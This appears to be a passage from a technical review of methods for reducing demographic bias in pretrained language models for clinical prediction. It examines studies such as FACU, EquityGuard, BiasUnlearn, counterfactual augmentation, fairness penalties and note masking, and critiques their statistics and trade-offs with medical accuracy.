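In *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models*, Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024) applied debiasing to medical associations. They used sentences such as "A [group] patient has [disease]" to test whether 15 models preferred diseases that stereotypes link with Black or LGBTQ+ patients. On average, the models preferred the stereotyped version in 74% of the racial comparisons and 78% of the LGBTQ+ ones. The four models trained on biomedical text all preferred it more often than the general models they were compared with.

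Those percentages probably overstate the bias. Many of the comparisons pair a stereotyped disease, such as hypertension, with another, such as leukaemia. A model may rate "hypertension" as more likely for any patient because the word is more common, and the test has no baseline to correct for this.

Xie and colleagues then tried SentenceDebias, iterative nullspace projection, and extra training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. SentenceDebias worked best, improving 51 of 60 results by their count, but the improvements were modest. Their table appears to show that it moved the average preference about 7 points closer to an even split for race and 5 points closer for LGBTQ+ terms. For BiomedGPT, a medical model based on Llama 2, the racial preference seems to have become about 15 points stronger.

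They also fine-tuned four debiased medical models on a set of general language tasks and three biomedical ones: answering questions about research abstracts, classifying text about cancer, and finding the names of drugs and diseases. Of the 48 results, 46 were lower than the original model's and two were equal. Most losses were under one point. Scores fell most on question answering, where SentenceDebias lowered BiomedGPT's accuracy from 76.1% to 73.9%. That difference is about 11 of the 500 test questions and could be chance, but the consistent direction across tasks suggests that debiasing does slightly reduce performance.

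Xie and colleagues suspect that debiasing removed useful medical information along with the stereotypes. They did not compare the fine-tuned models' errors between patient groups, which would have been nearly impossible with these tasks because they do not involve decisions about individual patients. Their results show that a debiased medical checkpoint can remain usable, but do not show whether it makes fairer predictions.

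### How FACU balances probabilities

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* follows the effect of debiasing through to decisions about people, though not patients. It introduces fairness-aware concept unlearning (FACU), which trains all of a model's weights on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" The possible answers are "women", the stereotyped answer, and "men". With p(s) as the probability of the stereotyped answer and p(c) as that of the other, FACU minimises:

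L = −λ₁L(unlearn) + λ₂L(learn) + λ₃L(gap) + λ₄L(norm)

The λs are positive weights that set the strength of each term:

- **L(unlearn)** is the average of −ln p(s). It has a minus sign in the total, so training makes the stereotyped answer less likely.
- **L(learn)** is the average of −ln p(c). Reducing it makes the other answer more likely.
- **L(gap)** is the average of (p(s) − p(c))², which is zero when the two answers are equally likely.
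- **L(norm)** measures how far the model's predictions on neutral questions have moved from the original model's. It discourages changes unrelated to gender.

As p(s) approaches zero, −ln p(s) grows without limit, so the first term alone can keep rewarding the model for lowering p(s) long after the two answers are balanced. The gap term penalizes moving past balance. The squared gap is 0.16 whether the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6.

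The researchers compared FACU with plain unlearning, which lacks the gap term, in three instruction-tuned models. They rescaled the two answers' probabilities to sum to 1 and measured the difference between them:

| Model | Original | Plain unlearning | FACU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.390 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 | 1.000, reversed | 0.092 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.984, reversed | 0.029 |

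Llama originally assigned 78% of the probability to the stereotyped answers, and FACU reduced this to 53%. Plain unlearning made Gemma and Phi choose the counter-stereotyped answer almost every time, replacing one strong bias with its opposite. FACU hardly affected how well any of the models predicted ordinary text.

The correction was weaker on other questions about gender. On one benchmark, Llama's gap fell from 0.616 to 0.427, and Phi's only from 0.631 to 0.600. Training on questions about loans and jobs might therefore do little to reduce an association between sex and heart disease.

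The experiments that removed individual terms support the method less clearly than the researchers suggest. They argue that all four terms are necessary, but Gemma's gap was smaller with only the learning term (0.074) than with the full method (0.092). The fourth term, as defined, only penalises departures from the original model, so training on it alone should change nothing. Yet Llama's gap fell from 0.560 to 0.398 in that test, so some other part of the training may have affected the gap.

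### Did the decisions become fairer?

The team then tested the models on three datasets: employment in Utah (22,835 people), income in the American census (48,842) and German credit applications (1,000). They turned each record into text that stated the person's sex, and measured gaps between men and women. In one set-up they froze the language model and trained a simple classifier on its vectors, and in the other they fine-tuned the model with LoRA. They applied no debiasing at this stage, so the original and FACU versions went through the same procedure.

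With three models, three datasets and three fairness measures, each set-up allowed 27 comparisons. FACU reduced the gap in 24 of them with frozen vectors and in 23 with LoRA. This table shows the demographic parity gaps of the LoRA models, before and after FACU:

| Model | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
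| Phi-3 Mini | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

The count of 23 is more impressive than the size of the changes. FACU removed nine-tenths of Llama's measured intrinsic gap, but only 12% of its parity gap on employment and 2% on income. Equalized odds improved somewhat more. Its measure, the sum of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, fell by 1 to 4 points on the two larger datasets.

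Many of these changes could be noise. If the team held out a fifth of the employment records for testing, a parity gap from one split would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, but Llama improved by only 0.6 points. The credit results are even less certain, because a fifth of that dataset is just 200 applicants. Llama's deterioration and Phi's large improvement there may both be due to chance. The fine-tuned models were also less accurate on credit (64% to 68%) than plain logistic regression (74%), so their gaps are weak evidence about a predictor that anyone would use.

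The team averaged results over only three splits of the data. For each split, they kept the model version with the highest test accuracy, then measured fairness on the same test data. They did not choose versions for fairness, which is reassuring, but a separate validation set would have given cleaner estimates of both accuracy and fairness.

The significance tests are also weaker evidence than the p-values suggest. The reported p-values match one-sided sign tests on the nine pairs of LoRA models. FACU reduced the parity gap in eight of the nine pairs, and the chance of eight or more reductions if each were a coin toss is (9 + 1)/2⁹, or about 0.02. A two-sided test would double that to 0.04. FACU reduced the gap in accuracy between men and women in seven pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.09. This is not significant, although one passage of the paper describes the improvements as significant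 on all three measures. The nine pairs are also not independent, because they share three datasets and three models.

A smaller parity gap is also not always fairer. In the Utah data, 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs, a real difference of 10 points. The original Llama's predictions differed by only 5 points, so narrowing that gap moved the predictions away from the true rates.

The experiment also did not include a checkpoint with the same extra training but no debiasing. In the hate speech experiments, such a control achieved most of the improvement between datasets. Because the experiment lacked this control, covered only two genders and used no clinical data, FACU is promising for hospitals but not ready for use.

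### Why embedding debiasing gave a different answer

Steed and colleagues found that SentDebias left the disparities in occupation predictions almost unchanged. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) reports that Kaneko and colleagues compared several methods and also found no benefit after fine-tuning. Several differences could explain why FACU seemed to do better.

The studies differ first in how much the later training could undo the changes to the model. Steed and colleagues altered RoBERTa's word vectors, then updated all of its weights on hundreds of thousands of biographies. FACU altered every weight, then froze the model or trained only small LoRA corrections on much less data. A model has less opportunity to relearn an association when most of its weights cannot change.

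FACU's training questions were also closer to the final tasks. They concerned money and work, and the team added some about income and employment to match the predictions it planned to test. The records also included each person's sex, so weakening an association with "women" could affect the prediction directly. The biographies had no pronouns, so the classifier had to rely on subtler cues that SentDebias may have missed.

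Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers judged success. Steed and colleagues mainly compared the pattern of disparities across occupations, whereas the FACU team counted every reduction, however small. The FACU team would count a fall from 0.308 to 0.303 as a success, while Steed and colleagues would see almost no change.

Running both methods on the same data, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, would distinguish between these explanations. If FACU lost its advantage under full fine-tuning, it would be of little use for small models such as NYUTron, which hospitals have the resources to fine-tune fully.

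Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, and in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* they argue that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will also be essentially unbiased. Their method, BiasUnlearn, learns a LoRA correction that makes stereotyped sentences less likely, and it swaps the training sets if the bias begins to reverse. They learned the correction on pretrained Mistral and Llama 3 models and added it to the instruction-tuned versions. Mistral's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 65% to 54%, and Llama's from 66% to 51%.

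This is good evidence that a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version represent stereotypes in similar ways. But Liu and colleagues added the correction after instruction tuning, so the tuning could not have undone it. To support their conclusion, they would need to debias the model before fine-tuning it. They also did not measure gaps between groups in a fine-tuned classifier.

### Reducing one bias and increasing another

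In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether reducing one bias affects others. They ran 160 experiments, applying four methods to ten models. Each experiment targeted gender, race, religion or profession bias, and they measured all four afterwards.

They used StereoSet, a benchmark in which a model chooses among a stereotyped sentence, a counter-stereotyped one and an unrelated one. The main score combines language ability with bias:

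ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) ÷ 50

LMS is the percentage of examples in which the model gives a relevant sentence a higher probability than the unrelated one. SS is the percentage in which it gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and the ideal value is 50. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 90 × (100 − 60)/50 = 72.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments. Scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements. When the researchers targeted race, for example, the average score fell by 1.7 points for race and by 3.2 for profession.

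The score can also fall because a model loses language ability, even if its bias stays the same. If the model above kept its SS of 60 but its LMS fell to 80, its score would drop from 72 to 64. The 31.5% figure therefore includes some damage to the model that is unrelated to stereotypes. Bias about religion is also hard to measure here, because there are only 78 examples and changing one answer moves SS by more than a point.

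Only one of the four methods, BiasEdit, changes the checkpoint's weights. Two others remove a direction from the vectors while the model is running, and the last adds instructions to the prompt. BiasEdit reduced the preference for stereotypes in 72.5% of experiments, compared with 35% to 45% for the others. A method that changed the preference only at random would reduce it in about 50% of experiments, so the low success rates are evidence about those three methods more than about altering checkpoints. BiasEdit's results also varied the most, and one run cut a model's language score by more than 20%.

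Chand and colleagues found that smaller models tended to lose more language ability, which is a concern for hospitals that fine-tune small checkpoints. They did not build any predictors, so the study does not show whether the side effects of debiasing persist after fine-tuning. The findings are still a good reason to measure bias by age, race and insurance after debiasing for sex, especially since one of these attributes can be a proxy for another.

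### Losing valid medical associations

Most debiasing methods aim to make a model treat groups alike. That is a reasonable goal for predicting loan defaults, but some diseases are more common in one group. The stereotyped diseases in the test by Xie and colleagues included sickle cell anaemia, which is far more common among Black Americans than white Americans. A model that scored the ideal 50% on this test would have lost a correct association. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the associations are medically necessary and leave it to clinicians to identify them.

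The loss could harm the patients whom debiasing was meant to help. Suppose a disease affects 5% of group A and 0.5% of group B, and a symptom multiplies the odds of having the disease by 10. A patient with the symptom then has a 34% risk in group A and a 5% risk in group B. If the groups are equal in size and the model cannot distinguish them, it will estimate a risk of 22% for both patients. A hospital that orders a test when the estimated risk is above 30% would miss every patient in group A who has this symptom and the disease.

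Fine-tuning can restore a valid association that debiasing removed if the labelled records contain enough examples. They often don't for rare diseases and small groups, which are also the cases where a pretrained model's medical knowledge is most useful. Debiasing may therefore do the most damage where fine-tuning on the hospital's data is least able to repair it.

Projection risks removing medical information along with demographic information, because the two can share a direction. When Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues patched OLMo, a vector taken from the words "prostate cancer" worked as a signal for "male". Subtracting the gender direction from such a model could weaken its representation of the disease, although they did not test this.

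Penalising changes to the original model, as FACU's fourth term does, should preserve medical knowledge but can also preserve the bias. A strong penalty limited debiasing in the FACU study, and in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025), a similar penalty kept a Llama model from learning the fairness objective effectively.

General tests may not show whether debiasing has removed useful medical associations. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) notes that debiasing can reduce language ability and accuracy, especially when it changes the weights, but found that a debiased diffusion language model did not score significantly lower on tests of general knowledge and instruction following. A medical checkpoint could pass the same tests after losing information about which patients are prone to sickle cell disease. A team would need its own list of associations to preserve, and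 should score the checkpoint on them before and after debiasing.

Some corrections carry little medical risk. A team can balance pronouns that refer to doctors and nurses, for instance, while leaving those that refer to patients unchanged. For diseases, it could aim for real prevalence instead of equality. About 64% of sarcoidosis patients are women, for example. FACU's gap term would push the model's share towards 50%, whereas a modified term could push it towards 64%:

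(0.36 × p(women) − 0.64 × p(men))²

This is zero when the two probabilities are in the ratio 64 to 36. None of the studies described here has tried it, and it would require reliable prevalence figures, which may not exist for a disease that doctors diagnose less readily in one group.

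## Fine-tuning methods that limit transfer

Fine-tuning may undo a correction made to the checkpoint beforehand. A team can avoid this during fine-tuning by changing the records, changing the training objective, or limiting how many weights it updates.

| Method | Effect on inherited bias | Effect on bias in the task data |
|---|---|---|
| Training on representative local records | Reduces it where the records contradict the checkpoint | Improves coverage of the local population, but doesn't correct biased labels |
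| Deleting group words or stigmatising phrases | Hides the words that trigger an association | Hides the same words, but leaves other proxies |
| Adding swapped copies, or penalising inconsistent answers | Reduces it for the details swapped | Reduces it for the details swapped |
| Penalising gaps in error rates | Reduces the total gap, whatever its source | Reduces the total gap, as judged by the labels |
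| Updating all the weights instead of a few | Gives training more scope to overwrite it | May cause the model to learn it more thoroughly |

Comparing very different models on the same records gives a rough idea of which source of bias matters more. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters flagged Asian patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, 31 percentage points less often than other patients. Two models not built on large language models had gaps of 32 and 34 points, which suggests that the records were mainly responsible. But REVEAL, another predictor based on a language model, had a gap of only 10 points, so a large gap was not inevitable with these records.

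### Training on local records

Many medical language models were pretrained on American hospital notes and published research. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. The models had to mark every medical problem, test and treatment in a note. The researchers fine-tuned each model once on American notes and once on Pakistani ones. Local clinicians labelled 200 of the Pakistani notes for training and testing. The table shows F1 scores on the Pakistani test notes. F1 combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of true items that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

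| Checkpoint | Fine-tuned on American notes | Fine-tuned on Pakistani notes |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| BioMegatron | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| BioBERT | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Fine-tuning on local notes improved every model by 12 to 20 points and reduced the difference between the best and worst checkpoints from 13 points to 5, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less. The improvement was specific to the hospital, and the locally tuned models scored only 0.42 to 0.62 on American notes.

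ChatGPT scored 0.91 without local fine-tuning, but the test was probably easier. Its recall is identical to its accuracy, which suggests that the score also counted ordinary words the model correctly left unmarked.

These results show better accuracy for the hospital's patients as a whole, which matters if the alternative is a model that works well only in America. They do not show that the models became fairer between groups of patients within Pakistan.

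### Deleting words

The simplest way to stop a model from using a word is to delete it from the text. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) ranked words by how much their use differs between notes about men and notes about women, then deleted them in that order. The list included "she" and "husband", but also medical terms such as "hysterectomy".

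To measure how much gender information remained, the team trained BERT to predict the patient's gender. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. On a collection of about 1,300 notes, deleting 20 obvious words lowered the score from 0.94 to −0.06 after one pass through the training data, but after ten passes it had risen back to 0.88. BERT had learned to use subtler clues, so testing after only one pass would have made the deletion look far more effective than it was.

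Deleting more words worked better. On MIMIC-III notes, removing the 268 most gendered words lowered the gender score from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Even after much heavier deletion, most of the ten diagnosis classifiers lost only 5% to 40% of their original scores. The classifier for urinary tract infections, which had little predictive power to begin with, lost all of it. These experiments mainly measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the gap in errors between men and women narrowed.

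Removing race-related information may also change very little. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, researchers took a model that reads pathology reports and removed internal features that helped to predict both the site of a cancer and the patient's race. The model's scores for white, Black and Asian patients moved by at most 1.1 points. Pathology reports describe tissue and contain little about the patient's background, so there may have been little racial bias to remove.

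### Finding stigmatising language

Judgemental wording is harder to delete because the same term can be an insult in one note and a clinical observation in another. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to label 1,015 passages from maternity notes as stigmatising, privileging or neutral. Each passage contained a term such as "compliant".

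A fine-tuned GatorTron model reached an F1 score of 0.96 on maternity notes but scored below 0.70 on notes from other specialties at another hospital. When trained on those notes instead, the model scored 0.71 on the maternity notes. A hospital that wants to clean its training data would therefore need to label some of its own notes.

Tools that detect stigmatising language can also be biased. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) studied 754 MIMIC-IV notes, roughly half of them about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients. They found stigmatising language in 62% of those patients' notes and 26% of the others. Their detector's false-positive rate differed by 15.8 percentage points between the two groups. A hospital that used such a tool to clean its records could delete more harmless text, and perhaps more medical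 information, from one group's notes than from the other's.

Setting a separate decision threshold for each group reduced the difference to 6.7 points and left accuracy at about 83%. This is encouraging, but the accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of only 151 notes. About 28 of those would be notes about gender-expansive patients that contain no stigmatising language, so each false alarm would change that group's false-alarm rate by about 3.6 points.

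Even with a perfect detector, developers would still have to decide whether to delete what it finds. In the earlier thought experiment about predicting violence, staff used the word "resistant" unfairly, but they also used it for 80% of the patients who later became violent. Deleting the word would remove useful information along with the bias.

### Swapping details

Counterfactual data augmentation keeps a detail, such as a patient's need for an interpreter, in the training data but makes it useless for predicting the label. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 triage notes, and 100 of them mention this need. Nurses labelled 20% of those patients as urgent, compared with 40% of the other 900. A model that used only this detail would learn to treat patients who need an interpreter as less urgent.

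The team now copies every note, reverses the detail in the copy and keeps the label the same. There are then 1,000 notes that mention an interpreter, and 20 + 360 = 380 of them are labelled "urgent". The other 1,000 notes also include 380 urgent ones. The rate is 38% in both sets, so the detail no longer predicts urgency.

Adding swapped copies also reduces inherited bias. In the linear example used earlier, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning without them left nine-tenths of the bias against a very small group in place. With swapped copies, the detail appears in half of the training examples, and the same bias falls from 0.5 to about 0.003 in 100 steps.

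Few notes mention race, so a team would have to insert it into most of them. If the inserted phrase always appeared in the same place, the model might learn to ignore it only there. Swapping demographic details also leaves proxies such as "vague historian" unchanged.

Swapping can erase valid medical differences, as can debiasing a checkpoint. It is safest for details that should never affect the decision, such as a patient's need for an interpreter when the task is to judge how ill the patient is.

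### Penalising inconsistent answers

A consistency penalty uses the same pairs but compares the model's predictions directly. If p(x) is the predicted probability for a note and p(x′) is the probability for its swapped copy, the training minimises:

L = L(task) + λ × average of (p(x) − p(x′))²

L(task) is the ordinary error on the labels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 to the two versions, the squared difference is 0.04.

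The penalty doesn't use the labels, so a team can also apply it to unlabelled notes. That is useful when a hospital has millions of notes but only a few thousand labels. The disadvantage is that the team has to choose λ. In the interpreter example, if the model uses only that detail and measures error on the labels by squared difference, the remaining gap between its predictions is:

gap = 20 points × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + λ)

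The 0.09 is the share of notes that mention an interpreter multiplied by the share that don't (0.1 × 0.9). The remaining gap is 9.5 points with λ = 0.1 and 1.7 points with λ = 1. A very strong penalty can also make the model unresponsive in general, which positive controls like those in the triage audit would reveal.

### EquityGuard

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, apply a penalty to the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. Their method, EquityGuard, uses three versions of each case:

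- The **anchor** mentions no social details, as in "a 40-year-old patient with Type 2 Diabetes".
- The **positive** adds one detail, such as the patient being African-American.
- The **negative** adds more or different details, such as the patient being African-American and having a low income.

If d is the distance between the vectors of two versions, the training minimises:

L = L(task) + 0.1 × sum over cases of max(0, 1 + d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative))

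This formula rewards the model for keeping the positive close to the anchor, which should reduce bias from any source. But it also rewards the model for moving the negative away, which works against that aim because the patient's illness is the same in all three versions. A model unaffected by social details would have distances of zero and incur a penalty of 1 for every case, while one that kept the positive in place but moved the negative (the low-income version) a distance of 1 away would incur none.

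The team tested EquityGuard on Llama 3 8B and Mistral v0.3. One task was to rank clinical trials by how well they suited a patient. The table gives NDCG@10 in percent, a standard ranking score that is higher when suitable trials appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Detail added | Llama 3 without EquityGuard | Llama 3 with it | Mistral without it | Mistral with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
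| None | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 71.1 |
| Native American | 67.7 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| Asian | 72.6 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 70.8 |
| LGBT+ | 57.4 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| Low income | 81.3 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 56.7 |
| Disabled | 79.1 | 59.9 | 50.4 | 56.9 |

EquityGuard made the scores for racial groups much more even, partly by lowering the highest ones. The results for social circumstances were erratic. Llama's score fell by 19 points for disabled patients, and Mistral's fell by 17 for low-income patients. The range of Llama's scores over the six social categories widened from 26 points to 30, although Ji and colleagues describe performance across these categories as more consistent.

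The flaw in the formula could explain some of this, because all three of the paper's example negatives add a social circumstance (low income, homelessness or illiteracy). Chance could also play a part, since the three trial-matching datasets contain only 183 patients in total.

On medical exam questions, EquityGuard lowered error rates for nearly every group. Llama's error rate fell from 22.0% to 20.3% when the question described a Black patient. But it also fell from 20.6% to 19.3% when the question named no group, so most of the improvement was in general accuracy. The gap between these two error rates narrowed only from 1.4 percentage points to 1.0.

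The comparison models had no mitigation. Training another model on the altered cases without the contrastive penalty would show whether plain augmentation works just as well. The researchers' work with medical experts to remove exam topics specifically about sex or race is worth copying, because it reduced the risk of penalising valid medical knowledge.

### Penalising gaps in error rates

A predictor can give consistent answers to paired cases and still miss more patients in one group. A group-fairness constraint targets the error rates themselves. To enforce equalized odds between groups A and B, a team would minimise the task error subject to:

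|TPR(A) − TPR(B)| ≤ ε and |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| ≤ ε

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and ε is the largest gap the team will accept. In practice, a team often adds a penalty to the training objective instead:

L = L(task) + λ × [(TPR(A) − TPR(B))² + (FPR(A) − FPR(B))²]

Error counts don't change smoothly as the weights change, so training replaces each rate with the average predicted probability among the sick or healthy patients in that group.

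The penalty applies to the total disparity, so a team doesn't need to know whether the bias came from the checkpoint or the records. But a predictor can also lower the penalty by missing more patients in the better-served group.

Small groups cause a practical problem because training usually processes only a few records at a time. If a group makes up 1% of patients and 2% of the group have the outcome, only about one in 160 batches of 32 records will include a group member with the outcome. The group's true-positive rate cannot be estimated from the other batches, and in the batches that do include such a patient, the estimate usually depends on that patient alone.

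In 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues tested a penalty inspired by equalized odds on several language models. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, a post by one of the researchers, reports that the penalty substantially reduced disparities in some transformers, especially where they were initially severe. Others lost overall accuracy or behaved unstably. Even where the main gap narrowed, disparities remained for combinations of race, sex and age.

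The most accurate and fairest model was a hierarchical convolutional network rather than a standard transformer, according to *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, a notice from UHN, the Toronto hospital network where Abulibdeh works. This model was designed to follow the layered structure of clinical records. For this task, the choice of architecture may have mattered as much as the penalty.

The models predicted a patient's race from the notes, so that hospitals could audit care when race was missing from their records. Everyone in a racial group therefore had the same correct label, and a disparity meant the model recognised one race more reliably than another. A penalty might behave differently in a model that predicts sepsis, where each group includes both sick and healthy patients.

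### How much of the checkpoint to keep

The choice between frozen vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning also affects how much bias can pass into the predictor. One might expect LoRA to preserve nearly all of the checkpoint's bias because it trains so few numbers. But removing a single association can require only a very small correction. Suppose a layer computes Wh from a vector h, and v is a direction of length 1 that encodes the patient's race. To make the layer ignore that direction, the correction has to be:

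BA = −(Wv)vᵀ

This is one column multiplied by one row, the smallest correction LoRA can make (rank 1). LoRA therefore has enough capacity to remove such an association if the training rewards removing it. Swapped copies or a consistency penalty would provide that reward, but ordinary labels may not. An association spread over many directions and layers, as race was in OLMo, would be harder to remove.

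The experiments on gendered words show how the checkpoint's influence can change with the method and the data. Minot and colleagues used two checkpoints to guess patients' gender:

| Test | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen vectors, original notes | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Full fine-tuning, original notes, one pass | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 gendered words deleted, ten passes | 0.88 | 0.56 |

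With frozen vectors, the checkpoints differed by 25 points in how well they recognised gender. After full fine-tuning they differed by only 2, because the notes contained obvious clues that either model could learn to use. The difference returned when those clues were gone. This fits the earlier evidence that a checkpoint matters more when the signal in the task data is subtle. The result is indirect evidence, because the test didn't measure how fairly the models diagnosed patients and the frozen vectors were used with a different kind of classifier.

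The other results so far are mixed. In the photograph experiments with the yellow square, training only the last layer preserved more bias than full fine-tuning did. In another study, models kept the checkpoint's cognitive biases under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A team can test this on its own predictor by fine-tuning one checkpoint both ways on the same records, with several seeds, and comparing the error rates in each group. Full fine-tuning seems better when the checkpoint has a harmful association and the records cover the affected patients well. When records are scarce or the labels are doubtful, keeping more of the checkpoint may be safer.

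### The cost in accuracy

Some mitigation methods reduce accuracy so much that the fairer predictor is hardly worth using. *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* (Mu, Bibars and colleagues, 2026) analysed video conversations with 39 people over 75. The inputs were facial expressions, voice, transcripts, pulse (estimated from slight changes in skin colour), and each person's age, sex and education. Pretrained models, including a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, turned some of these inputs into features, and the team trained mostly simple classifiers on them.

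They then set a separate decision threshold for each group after training. For the cognitive tasks, fairness improved for every attribute, but F1 fell by more than 0.15. For psychological well-being, the equalized odds ratio, which is 1 when error rates are equal across groups, rose by between 0.41 and 0.65, while F1 fell by as much as 0.26 to 0.36. If F1 began near the model's overall score of 0.67, the largest losses would leave it below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing.

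These losses are probably due more to the small sample than to fairness. In each run, the team chose the thresholds using about six people, so some groups would have had only one or two members, or none. The study also provides little evidence about language models, because the best model for well-being used faces, pulse and demographic details but no language, and the features from the large Llama model contributed little to any task.

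Other studies found much smaller losses in performance. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes* tested three mitigation methods on heart failure patients, apparently without a language model. Each method reduced disparities and only slightly lowered the C statistic, which is the same as AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome. In the study of stigmatising language, separate thresholds changed accuracy by about one note in 151. The loss therefore has to be measured for each predictor, with error rates reported for every group before and after mitigation.

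### When the labels are wrong

All these methods can fail if the labels are biased. Suppose a hospital wants to predict heart disease, and that 200 of its 1,000 male patients and 200 of its 1,000 female patients have it. Some have chest pain and the rest have only fatigue. Doctors diagnose everyone with chest pain and miss everyone with fatigue:

| | Sick patients with chest pain (diagnosed) | Sick patients with fatigue (missed) | Share of sick patients diagnosed |
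|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Women | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A predictor fine-tuned on these diagnoses learns to predict heart disease from chest pain but not from fatigue. Changing "man" to "woman" in a note doesn't affect its prediction, so swapped copies add no new information and the consistency penalty is zero. Deleting gendered or stigmatising words also has no effect, because the predictor relies on symptoms. Measured against these diagnoses, it finds every case in both sexes with no false positives, so it satisfies equalized odds perfectly. But it misses half of the women who actually have heart disease, compared with a fifth of the men.

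More records from the same hospital would contain the same mistake. A better checkpoint might have learned from medical texts that fatigue can be a sign of heart disease, but fine-tuning on them would train it to ignore this, and full fine-tuning could do so most completely.

The remedy is to correct the labels. The hospital could check whether patients whom doctors sent home later had a heart attack or were diagnosed elsewhere, and relabel their earlier notes. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that correcting the target substantially increased the share of Black patients selected for extra care in the American programme that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness.

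## Safeguards when the predictor is in use

A hospital may discover a disparity after it has bought a predictor or finished fine-tuning one, when it can no longer change the weights. It can still change the text that the predictor reads, the calculations inside the model as it runs, or the score at which staff act. It can also track the results and stop using the predictor if they are bad enough.

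### Hiding demographic details

The simplest safeguard is to remove a patient's race from the notes before they reach the predictor. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this hides race. The team deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes on about 58,000 Black and white patients from a hospital in Boston and another in New York. Models could still tell the two groups apart, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The most accurate model used only word counts, so detecting race did not require a language model. After the team also removed the 25 words most predictive of each race from the Boston notes, the AUROC was still 0.73.

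Some of the clues were diseases more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others may reflect what nurses noticed or chose to write. "Reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, possibly because staff are worse at spotting skin damage on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. A hospital could delete "husband" with little loss of clinical information, but a clinical predictor needs to know about asthma and bruising.

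Doctors could not see these clues. When 42 physicians each guessed the race of ten patients from masked notes, they were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. So even if a staff member finds no sign of race in a masked note, a model may still be able to infer it.

Adam and colleagues then simulated an unfair treatment decision. They gave an imaginary condition to half of 4,028 real patients and, within that half, assigned treatment more often to white patients. A simple model trained on the masked notes reproduced roughly a third of the disparity. A gap of 10 percentage points in the training data led to a gap of 3 in the model's recommendations, and a gap of 30 led to nearly 10. The simulation had no unmasked version, so it doesn't show how much the masking helped. The simulated bias also came from the labels rather than from a pretrained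 model.

Masking an explicit word can still help when a paired-case test shows that the word triggers a biased answer. But few of the discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace studied mentioned race, so masking it would have left most of them unchanged. Removing race from the training data has limits too. In a postpartum depression study described in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022), it reduced disparities less than giving some training examples more weight.

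A hospital could also have a language model rewrite each note in neutral terms. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tests this on case descriptions with stigmatising language, and *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) on text in patients' own words. Like the detectors of stigmatising language described earlier, the rewriting model would need its own audit for errors that differ between groups.

### Asking the model to ignore demographics

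A hospital can tell some predictors to disregard race or sex, but not a classifier like NYUTron, which doesn't take written instructions. Ahsan and Wallace added the sentence "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" to five tests on hospital summaries and pain cases. It significantly reduced the effect of stated race in four. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the model over-corrected and became more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

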